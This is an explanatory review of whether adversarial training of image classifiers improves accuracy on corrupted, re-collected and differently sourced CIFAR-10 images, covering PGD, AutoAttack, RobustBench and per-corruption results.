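# Does adversarial robustness carry over to corrupted, re-collected and differently sourced images?

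## What are adversarial robustness and distribution shift, and how are they measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps classifying pictures correctly when someone slightly alters them to cause mistakes. Distribution shift is a difference in how the training pictures and the pictures the classifier is later used on were produced, such as a dirty lens or a different website. A shift can occur without an attacker, and it usually changes pictures much more than an attacker does. Whether training against attacks also helps with shifts has to be tested, and early results on corrupted images conflicted.

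Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Researchers train classifiers on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000. The test images are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source and selection process as the training images. Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unattacked test images that a classifier labels correctly. An ordinary modern network reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10.

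### Small changes and their limits

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x that makes a classifier give x + δ a label other than y, the correct label for x. The size of δ has to be limited, because otherwise painting a dog over a cat would count as an adversarial perturbation. Researchers set the limit with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius ε (epsilon), which is the largest size allowed.

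A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one of those numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values running from 0 to 1, the usual radii are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity attacker may change every value by up to eight steps. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took both radii from earlier work for their benchmark, *RobustBench*, reasoning that changes this small should not alter the true label.

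Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can move each value by only about 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly, but can move a single value by 127/255 if the others stay fixed.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on the worst permitted version of each image instead of the image itself. Their objective is

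minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem: find parameters that keep even that loss low.

No formula gives the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in small steps. (Here the search climbs, despite the name, because the attacker wants a high loss.) It starts from a random point within the radius. For an L-infinity limit, one step is

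x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each colour value. Its sign gives only the direction, up or down, and α is the distance moved. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

If a pixel's red value is 120 in the original photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 8 allows it to range from 112 to 128. If earlier steps have raised the value to 127 and the gradient is still positive, a step of size 2 raises it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, and the search then computes a new gradient at the altered picture. With an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

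After the last step, the trainer feeds the perturbed picture to the network with its original label and updates θ as usual. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, which requires roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, partly justifies this procedure by showing that updating on the exact worst case lowers the whole min-max objective if the loss is smooth. Neural networks violate that condition, and PGD finds only approximate worst cases, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the runs ended at very similar losses. This made it unlikely, though not impossible, that gradient-based attacks were missing perturbations with much higher loss.

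### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Nobody can try them all, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard, in practice hopeless at scale, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that survive it. An image may survive because no harmful perturbation exists or because the attack failed to find one, and the count cannot separate the two cases. The true robust accuracy is at most the measured one. (Certification methods approach from the other side and prove a lower bound, often a very loose one.)

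Measured robustness depends on the attack. One network from Mądry and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Because of this rounding, one published CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, but only 41.16% under an attack whose loss ignores the scale of the network's scores.

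Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same search on the scale-free loss, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and keeps those random changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

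An image counts against a model's robust accuracy if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models this way and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Adversarial training held up comparatively well. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, for example, fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

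AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It lowered one model's robust accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks, since that usually means the gradients are misleading. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Robust accuracies from before 2020 are somewhat doubtful unless someone has measured them again.

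### Three shifted versions of the CIFAR-10 test

CIFAR-10-C contains common corruptions, synthetic damage of the kind that cameras, weather and file formats cause. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote code for 15 of them in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
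| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 variants of every test image. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the collection for ImageNet, a much larger dataset of web photographs, and released CIFAR-10-C alongside it. They discouraged training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen. Corruption accuracy is standard accuracy averaged over all corruption types and severities. It is an average-case measure because the corruptions don't depend on the classifier being tested, whereas robust accuracy is a worst-case measure.

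A gentler test is to collect new images by the original dataset's procedure, which produces a resampling shift. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a test set, now called CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines had returned for some 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. One researcher took the role of CIFAR-10's student annotators and followed their instruction sheet to pick about 9,000 candidates from the unused images under those keywords. A second researcher removed the doubtful ones. The team then sampled from the remaining images to match the original mix of keywords, and removed near-duplicates of each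 other and of any CIFAR-10 image. They ran no classifier on the new images until the collection was complete.

The new test set has about 2,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by a little over one point either way. The accuracy of widely used networks fell by much more than that, from around 93% on the original test set to about 85% on the new one, although the two sets look almost alike.

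CINIC-10 tests the third kind, a source shift, in which images of the same classes come from another collection. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, combined all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and divided the total into training, validation and test splits of 90,000 each. The ImageNet images are noisier than the CIFAR-10 images because the object is not always central and the deer class includes some cows and goats. A few of the errors counted against a classifier on CINIC-10 are therefore due to the labels.

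The composition of the CINIC-10 test split matters more, because 20,000 of its images come from CIFAR-10. They are the entire original test set and 10,000 images drawn at random from the original training set. More than a fifth of the split therefore has no distribution shift, and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has already seen half of these unshifted images with their labels. If a classifier scores 95% on the CIFAR-10 test set, 100% on its own training images and 70% on the ImageNet images, its accuracy on the full split is 76%. The measured drop is then 19 points, although the drop on the ImageNet images is 25. File names record where each image came from, so an experimenter can avoid the problem by testing on the ImageNet images alone.

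### RobustBench

Comparisons across many classifiers depend heavily on RobustBench, a public collection that Croce and colleagues started in 2020. It ranks published models on leaderboards and offers many of them for download in its Model Zoo. It accepts only classifiers that standard attacks can test fairly, which means they must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time, and run no optimisation procedure while classifying. In 2021 Croce and colleagues analysed the CIFAR-10 models then in the Zoo under all three shifts: 39 trained for L-infinity robustness, 17 for L2 robustness, and seven built to withstand corruptions.

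These models come from dozens of separate papers and differ in architecture, size and use of extra training images, as well as in how they resist attack. A trend across the Zoo is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of adversarial training than an experiment that changes only the training method.

The leaderboards have moved on since then, at least for L-infinity, where the best robust accuracy was 66.56% in 2021. The tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the software now give these figures for CIFAR-10:

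| Leaderboard | Models in the 2021 analysis | Best score now | Standard accuracy of the best model | Score of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 39 | 73.71% robust accuracy | 93.68% | 0% |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 17 | 84.97% robust accuracy | 95.54% | 0% |
| Common corruptions | 7 | 92.78% corruption accuracy | 96.56% | 73.46% |

Progress at the top of the leaderboards seems to have slowed. The leading L-infinity entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 L-infinity and 20 L2 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboards, none of them published after 2024. Bunzel ranks a different model first, at 75.28%, but RobustBench's own table lists that model at 73.10%. The most likely explanation is that a stronger attack has since lowered the figure, because RobustBench records the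 result of the best reported attack as well as AutoAttack's.

### Two outcomes under shift

"Robust under distribution shift" can mean two things, and papers do not always make clear which. It can refer to accuracy on shifted images, which is how often the classifier correctly labels, for example, foggy or re-collected photographs without an attack. It can also refer to robust accuracy on shifted images, which is how often the classifier still labels them correctly when an attacker adds the worst perturbation within the radius to each one. Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on the same images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

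A network's accuracy and its robust accuracy can differ widely. The ordinary network in RobustBench's tables labels 73.46% of corrupted images correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero on both the original test set and the shifted ones. Croce and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy in 2021 and plotted them separately. A gain in one is a poor guide to the size of the gain in the other.

### The cost in standard accuracy

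Robust training usually lowers standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% on clean images after adversarial training, while the same architecture scored 95.2% without it. Their explanation was that the boundary between two classes must now stay clear of a whole region around each training image, which requires a more complicated boundary and a larger network. Some of the small networks they trained against PGD assigned every image to one class.

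Adversarially robust models still lose accuracy on clean images, but less than they used to. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with the published accuracy of ordinary networks of the same or the nearest architecture, and found that the robust models scored an average of 7.6 points lower for L-infinity models on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points lower for L2 models. More than half of those comparisons used a related architecture because there was no exact match, but the exact matches alone give slightly larger gaps of 7.9 and 4.0 points. Extra training data helps. The best L2 model in the 2021 analysis used it and scored 95.74% on clean images, about a point above RobustBench's ordinary network.

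### Effective robustness

This cost complicates any comparison under shift. A classifier that starts eight points behind may lose less when the images change and still finish behind. Conversely, a better score on shifted images may only reflect a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction that they named effective robustness:

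ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the original test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The trend function β, fitted to ordinary models, predicts acc₂ from acc₁. A classifier with no special resistance to the shift lies on the trend and has ρ = 0.

Recht and colleagues tested 30 classifiers and found that accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was close to 1.62 times the accuracy on CIFAR-10 minus 65.5, in percentage points. For a hypothetical adversarially trained classifier that scores 87% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-10.1, this trend predicts 75.4% on CIFAR-10.1, so its effective robustness is +2.6 points. If the same architecture with ordinary training scores 95% on CIFAR-10 and lies on the trend, it scores 88.4% on CIFAR-10.1. The adversarially trained classifier then mislabels about twice as many of the new images, despite its positive effective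 robustness.

Taori and colleagues saw this problem and defined a second measure, relative robustness, which is the treated model's accuracy under shift minus that of the same model without the treatment. In the example, it is −10.4 points. They call a treatment useful only if both measures are positive.

Effective robustness is also only as reliable as its baseline. Taori and colleagues warn that the trend may differ for other shifts, and may depend on things besides standard accuracy, such as architecture. For CIFAR-10.1, 24 of the 30 classifiers used to fit the line score above 92% on the original test set. The L-infinity models on RobustBench average 87.5%, where the line is based on only six older or simpler classifiers, so a small positive or negative effective robustness there is weak evidence.

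## Are adversarially trained classifiers more accurate on corrupted images?

Adversarially trained classifiers can be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, by eight points or more, if the training radius is much smaller than the one that gives the best resistance to attack. Early studies had conflicting results. They missed this gain because they tested networks that other groups had built to withstand attacks.

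### The early disagreement

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, expected a gain. They argued that the errors an attacker finds close to an image and the errors a network makes in random noise have the same cause, so training that reduces one kind should reduce the other. They ran the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on corrupted images, and it labelled 80.9% of them correctly, against 76.3% for an ordinary network. It did so although its standard accuracy was about eight points lower. (Their average covers 15 corruptions, but speckle noise and Gaussian blur take the places of Gaussian noise and frost. This probably understates the gain a little, since adversarially trained networks do especially well on Gaussian noise.)

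Ford and colleagues could not repeat the test on ImageNet because nobody had yet released an ImageNet network with much resistance to attack. A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested such networks in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* and found the opposite. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a standard network design with 50 layers) scored 29.1%, while an ordinary one scored 39.2%. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. A milder variant, training against universal perturbations (single changes meant to fool a network on any image), raised the score of AlexNet, an older network, from 21.1% to 22.2%.

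The two groups agreed that adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Rusak and colleagues measured a fall from 86.9% to 75.6% for an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The likely reason, according to Ford and colleagues, is that the digits are almost purely black and white, so a network can resist small L-infinity changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, which doesn't help against larger noise.

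On photographs, the two studies differed in dataset, network and training method, so neither could show what caused the disagreement. The robust ResNet-50 was also weak even on clean images, labelling only 60.5% of them correctly, about 15 percentage points fewer than the ordinary one.

### The effect of the radius

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, objected that earlier studies had used existing robust networks without adjusting the radius. Those networks' developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks, and a different one might work better for corruptions.

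Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and searched over a grid of perturbation radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255. Every training image was adversarial, and the only other changes were random flips and crops. For small radii, they replaced the PGD search with a single step of the full radius, so training took only about twice as much computation as usual. At large radii, this shortcut can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists single-step attacks but remains vulnerable to attacks with several steps. To avoid this, they used ten PGD steps at 8/255.

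Corruption accuracy was 74.5% with standard training and 82.7% with L-infinity adversarial training at a radius of 1/255. At the usual radius of 8/255 it was 73.8%, slightly lower than with standard training. With L2 training, accuracy also rose and then fell as the radius grew, from 78.2% at 0.01 to a peak of 83.4% at 0.1, then down to 79.4% at the usual 0.5 and 73.7% at 1. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the best L-infinity radius also raised corruption accuracy, from 75.6% to 84.8%, and the best L2 radius raised it to 85.5%.

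Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, ran a separate sweep with PGD training throughout. They also attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255:

| Training radius | ResNet-18, corruption accuracy | ResNet-18, accuracy under attack | WideResNet-28-10, corruption accuracy | WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under attack |
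|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82.0% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 22.1% |
| 4/255 | 80.2% | 36.2% | 82.5% | 41.2% |
| 8/255 | 75.5% | 48.8% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 52.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% |

Among these four radii, the ranking by accuracy on corrupted images is exactly the reverse of the ranking by attack resistance, so the most attack-resistant network is the worst on corrupted images. The ordinary networks in this study scored only 66.0% and 58.5%, far below the 73% to 76% that other groups measured, so the gain over standard training looks larger here than it probably is.

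### Why corruption accuracy rises and then falls

Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall to the drop in standard accuracy. Corruption accuracy equals standard accuracy minus the average number of points a network loses when images are corrupted, and a larger radius changes both terms.

Adversarial training at 1/255 lowered standard accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 95.1% to 93.3%, while nearly halving the loss to corruption, from 20.5 points to 10.6. Larger radii have less room to help, because only 10.6 points of that loss remain, and they lower standard accuracy more. RobustBench lists a much larger network, trained at 8/255 without extra data, that loses 8.9 points to corruption. That loss is only slightly smaller, and because the network's standard accuracy is 85.3%, its accuracy on corrupted images is 76.4%.

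A second entry from the same paper supports this account. It has the same architecture and radius but used extra training images. Its accuracy is 5.8 points higher on clean images and 5.5 points higher on corrupted ones. The extra images may also help with corruptions directly.

Sridhar and colleagues instead attribute the decline to changes in the features just before the network's last activation function. They give the standard accuracy of all their adversarially trained networks as around 85%, in which case the trade-off could not explain the decline. But their own attack results make that figure doubtful for the largest radius. The ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under an attack of radius 2/255 and 65.2% under one of 4/255. Extrapolating linearly to a radius of zero gives a standard accuracy of about 77%. The loss of standard accuracy therefore probably accounts for much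 of the decline in their sweep too.

The trade-off also helps explain why, at 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points and Kireev and colleagues a loss of 0.7. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and other training settings. On RobustBench, the networks trained at 8/255 score from 76.37% to 82.82% on corrupted images, against 73.46% for the ordinary network, and the two that scored highest used extra training data. Training at this radius can help or slightly harm accuracy on corrupted images, depending on how much standard accuracy the rest of the recipe preserves. A radius of 1/255 or 2/255 helped in all of these sweeps.

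### The smaller gain on ImageNet-100

The choice of radius explains only part of what Rusak and colleagues saw. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth class and images of 224 by 224 pixels, because a grid search on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute. With the best radius for each norm, corruption accuracy rose from 47.5% to 47.7% for L-infinity training and to 48.4% for L2 training. Standard accuracy fell slightly, from 86.6% to 86.5% and 86.3% respectively.

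Tuning therefore avoided the ten-point losses of 2020 but improved corruption accuracy very little. The 0.2-point L-infinity improvement on ImageNet-100 may just be random variation between training runs. When Kireev and colleagues repeated a related method on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds, its corruption accuracy also had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

The benefit of L2 adversarial training depends on how badly the image is corrupted. On ImageNet-100, the L2 network was 0.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one at the mildest severity and 2.5 points more accurate at the worst. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate at all five severities, and its lead grew from 3.5 points to 13.9.

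### AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) did find a substantial gain on the full ImageNet, using a modified form of adversarial training. They suspected that adversarial training hurts standard accuracy because clean and adversarial images have different statistics. Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, that mean and variance fit neither kind.

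Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean and adversarial images together, using separate normalisation layers for the adversarial ones and sharing all other parameters. After training, it discards the extra layers and classifies with the ones fitted to clean images. The radii were again small, between 1 and 4 out of 255.

AdvProp raised the standard ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the strongest networks of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It also lowered the network's mean corruption error by 6.5 points to 52.9%. (This measure divides a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averages the results.) The six smallest networks in the same family improved by 2.1 to 6.1 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 and again found a 6.5-point improvement on ImageNet-C, while standard accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

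On CIFAR-10, AdvProp's separate layers made little difference to accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues measured 82.9% with AdvProp and 82.7% with plain L-infinity training, although AdvProp had higher standard accuracy (94.7% against 93.3%). They conclude that the simpler method is enough, particularly since AdvProp can take up to 50% more training time. They compared the two only on CIFAR-10, so the result does not show that plain training with a small radius would match AdvProp on ImageNet.

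### Comparison with data augmentation

The main alternative to adversarial training is data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images. AugMix is the best-known version designed for corruptions. It makes three altered copies of each image, applying one to three random operations, such as rotation, to each copy. It then blends the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. An optional consistency loss penalises the network when its predictions for the clean and altered versions of an image differ.

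*AugMix* (2019) measured what each part of its method contributes on CIFAR-10-C. A Wide ResNet had an error rate of 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with a single random chain. Mixing several chains lowered the error to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%.

DeepAugment takes another route and passes the training images through an image-to-image network that distorts them. Kireev and colleagues compared both methods with adversarial training on the same ResNet-18. Their results on CIFAR-10 also include RLAT, a variant of their own that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the image:

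| Training | Standard accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Calibration error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% | 10.1% |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepAugment | 94.1% | 85.3% | 8.7% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.9% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.5% |
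| AugMix with consistency loss and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 5.4% |

Classifiers trained with data augmentation are more accurate on corrupted images than adversarially trained ones, and they lose less standard accuracy. The gap in corrupted-image accuracy is much wider on ImageNet-100, where AugMix with its consistency loss reached 59.3% and L2 adversarial training reached 48.4%.

Combining the two approaches still improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, adding L2 adversarial training to AugMix raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.3%, and adding L-infinity training raised it to 87.8%. When AugMix already included the consistency loss, training with either norm added only 0.4 points and RLAT added 1.0. RLAT also raised DeepAugment's accuracy from 85.3% to 87.8%. On ImageNet-100, where RLAT alone gained only 1.3 points over standard training, it added 1.8 points to AugMix with the consistency loss. Adversarial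 training therefore seems to provide a benefit that these augmentations don't, though its gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller when the augmentation alone was more accurate.

### Overlap and tuning

This comparison may favour augmentation, which can train the network on distortions similar to those in the test. To avoid this, AugMix leaves out operations on contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, but Rusak and colleagues point out that some overlap may remain. AugMix still uses posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels and produces images that look much like the result of JPEG compression, one of the 15 test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues also cite work by Mintun and colleagues suggesting that the most effective augmentations look most like the test corruptions. Some of AugMix's lead may therefore come from this similarity, though the results do not show how much.

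L-p adversarial training uses no such list of visual effects, but Kireev and colleagues chose the best radius by its score on the same 15 corruptions they used to report results. To check whether this mattered, they chose the radius again using four corruptions that the benchmark reserves for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. On CIFAR-10, the chosen radius did not change for either norm or for RLAT. On ImageNet-100, the L-infinity radius changed, but the test accuracy stayed at 47.7%.

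The check is more reassuring about familiar kinds of corruption than unfamiliar ones, because speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the main test. The L2 results are also reassuring, because every tested radius from 0.05 to 0.2 gives an accuracy between 81.9% and 83.4%, so a poor choice among them would lower accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Choosing the radius by resistance to attack is a greater risk, because it leads to a radius of 0.5 or more.

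### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when it labels images with 80% confidence. Kireev and colleagues measured the expected calibration error. They sorted the predictions into 15 bands by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more images.

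On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error fell from 16.6% with standard training to 10.8% with L-infinity adversarial training and 10.5% with L2. All the CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident, but part of this is easy to correct by dividing a network's scores by a constant, chosen on clean images, before converting them to probabilities. After this correction, the L2 network was still better calibrated, at 5.8% error compared with 11.3% for the standard network. On clean images, adversarial training made calibration slightly worse, at 3.9% and 3.7% error compared with 2.9% for standard training.

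Calibration error kept falling as the radius grew, even where accuracy was falling too. A low calibration error does not by itself make a classifier good, since a network that always gave each of the ten classes a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. At the small radii, however, both accuracy and calibration improved.

So far, adversarial training has clearly improved calibration only on CIFAR-10, and the results on ImageNet-100 are weaker. There, L-infinity training raised the calibration error on corrupted images from 10.0% to 12.4%. L2 training lowered it to 9.4%, but after the correction the error was 6.5% for the L2 network and 6.4% for the ordinary one.

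### The leaders on CIFAR-10-C and later work

The two entries tied for first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard, at 92.78% accuracy, do not rely on adversarial training. One is an ensemble of networks with 95% of their connections removed. The other, NoisyMix, combines data augmentation, injected noise and a training term that rewards stable predictions.

The third entry, at 92.17%, does use adversarial training, but without an L-p limit on the pixels. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) runs each image through a second network that redraws it, and searches for small changes to that network's parameters that make the redrawn image hardest to classify. The resulting alterations look more like real corruptions than L-p-limited changes do. *AugMax* (2021) applies a similar idea to AugMix by searching for combinations of its random operations that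 are hard to classify.

Networks trained within an L-p limit rank lower. The best, a very large L2 network trained with extra data, is twelfth with 88.23% accuracy. The ResNet-18 that combines AugMix with RLAT is sixth with 89.60%, although it is far smaller and uses no extra data. The best L-infinity network reaches 82.82%. The ordinary network is last of the 23 entries, so every adversarially trained classifier on the list is more accurate.

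None of these entries is newer than 2022, and later experiments have added little. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) used a small radius of 2/255 and reported 94.0% standard accuracy and a corruption accuracy 3.69 points above RLAT's. If RLAT's corruption accuracy there was the 84.1% that Kireev and colleagues measured, the new method's is about 87.8%, close to that of AugMix with its consistency loss. This result suggests that a better training recipe can still improve on the 2021 results without a large radius.

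*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compared several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Its method was the most accurate at every severity, but its average accuracy was only 0.57 points above that of plain adversarial training. The comparison did not vary the radius, and the 2021 and 2022 sweeps still seem to be the most detailed evidence on how the radius affects accuracy on corrupted images.

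Interest in these benchmarks may also be declining because they are less useful for testing large models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on images from across the web, since those images already include blur and JPEG artefacts. This matters less for the CIFAR-10-C experiments described here, most of which used networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

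## Which corruptions do they handle better, and which worse?

Adversarially trained classifiers are usually more accurate than ordinary ones on noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and some kinds of blur, and less accurate on fog and low contrast. These differences can exceed 20 points in either direction, but are hidden when accuracy is averaged across corruptions. The leading explanation is that adversarial training makes a network depend more on coarse structure and less on fine detail. Several experiments support this explanation, but it failed one direct test on fog.

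### Results for each corruption

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 15 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. The adversarially trained network appears to be the one from Mądry and colleagues that Ford and colleagues tested earlier, since the scores match. The last column divides the adversarially trained network's error rate by the ordinary network's, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

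| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 0.46 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 0.55 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | 0.61 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 0.68 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 0.73 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 82.8% | 0.88 |
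| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 1.02 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 1.07 |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | 1.17 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 1.30 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0% | 81.8% | 1.30 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 2.55 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 2.73 |

Yin and colleagues used the same slightly unusual set of 15 corruptions as Ford and colleagues, but this choice makes little difference to the average. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, tested all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and using the usual 15 would change their average gain by less than half a point.

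Chan and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller network, a ResNet-18 they trained with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 75.2% on Gaussian noise and from 50.2% to 73.3% on glass blur. It fell from 86.2% to 56.4% on fog and from 75.1% to 41.2% on contrast. These losses are larger than those in the table, partly because standard accuracy also fell further, from 93.1% to 79.3%.

### Average accuracy and mean corruption error

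Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the adversarially trained network in the table is better, at 81.0% against 77.3%. By another common summary, mean corruption error (mCE), it is worse. Yin and colleagues define this measure as

mCE(f) = 100 × (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f₀) ]

where K is the number of corruptions, Eₖ,ₛ(f) is the error rate of network f on corruption k at severity s, and f₀ is a baseline network. The baseline here is the ordinary network, which therefore scores exactly 100. Lower is better, and the adversarially trained network scores 108.

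The two summaries disagree because mCE averages ratios of error rates. On glass blur, adversarial training lowers the error rate from 43.2% to 19.8%, an accuracy gain of 23 points and a ratio of 0.46. On brightness, it raises it from 5.1% to 13.0%, an accuracy loss of 8 points and a ratio of 2.55. In the accuracy average, the glass-blur gain counts about three times as much as the brightness loss. In mCE, the brightness loss counts almost three times as much as the glass-blur gain, because the brightness ratio is 1.55 above 1 and the glass-blur ratio is 0.54 below 1.

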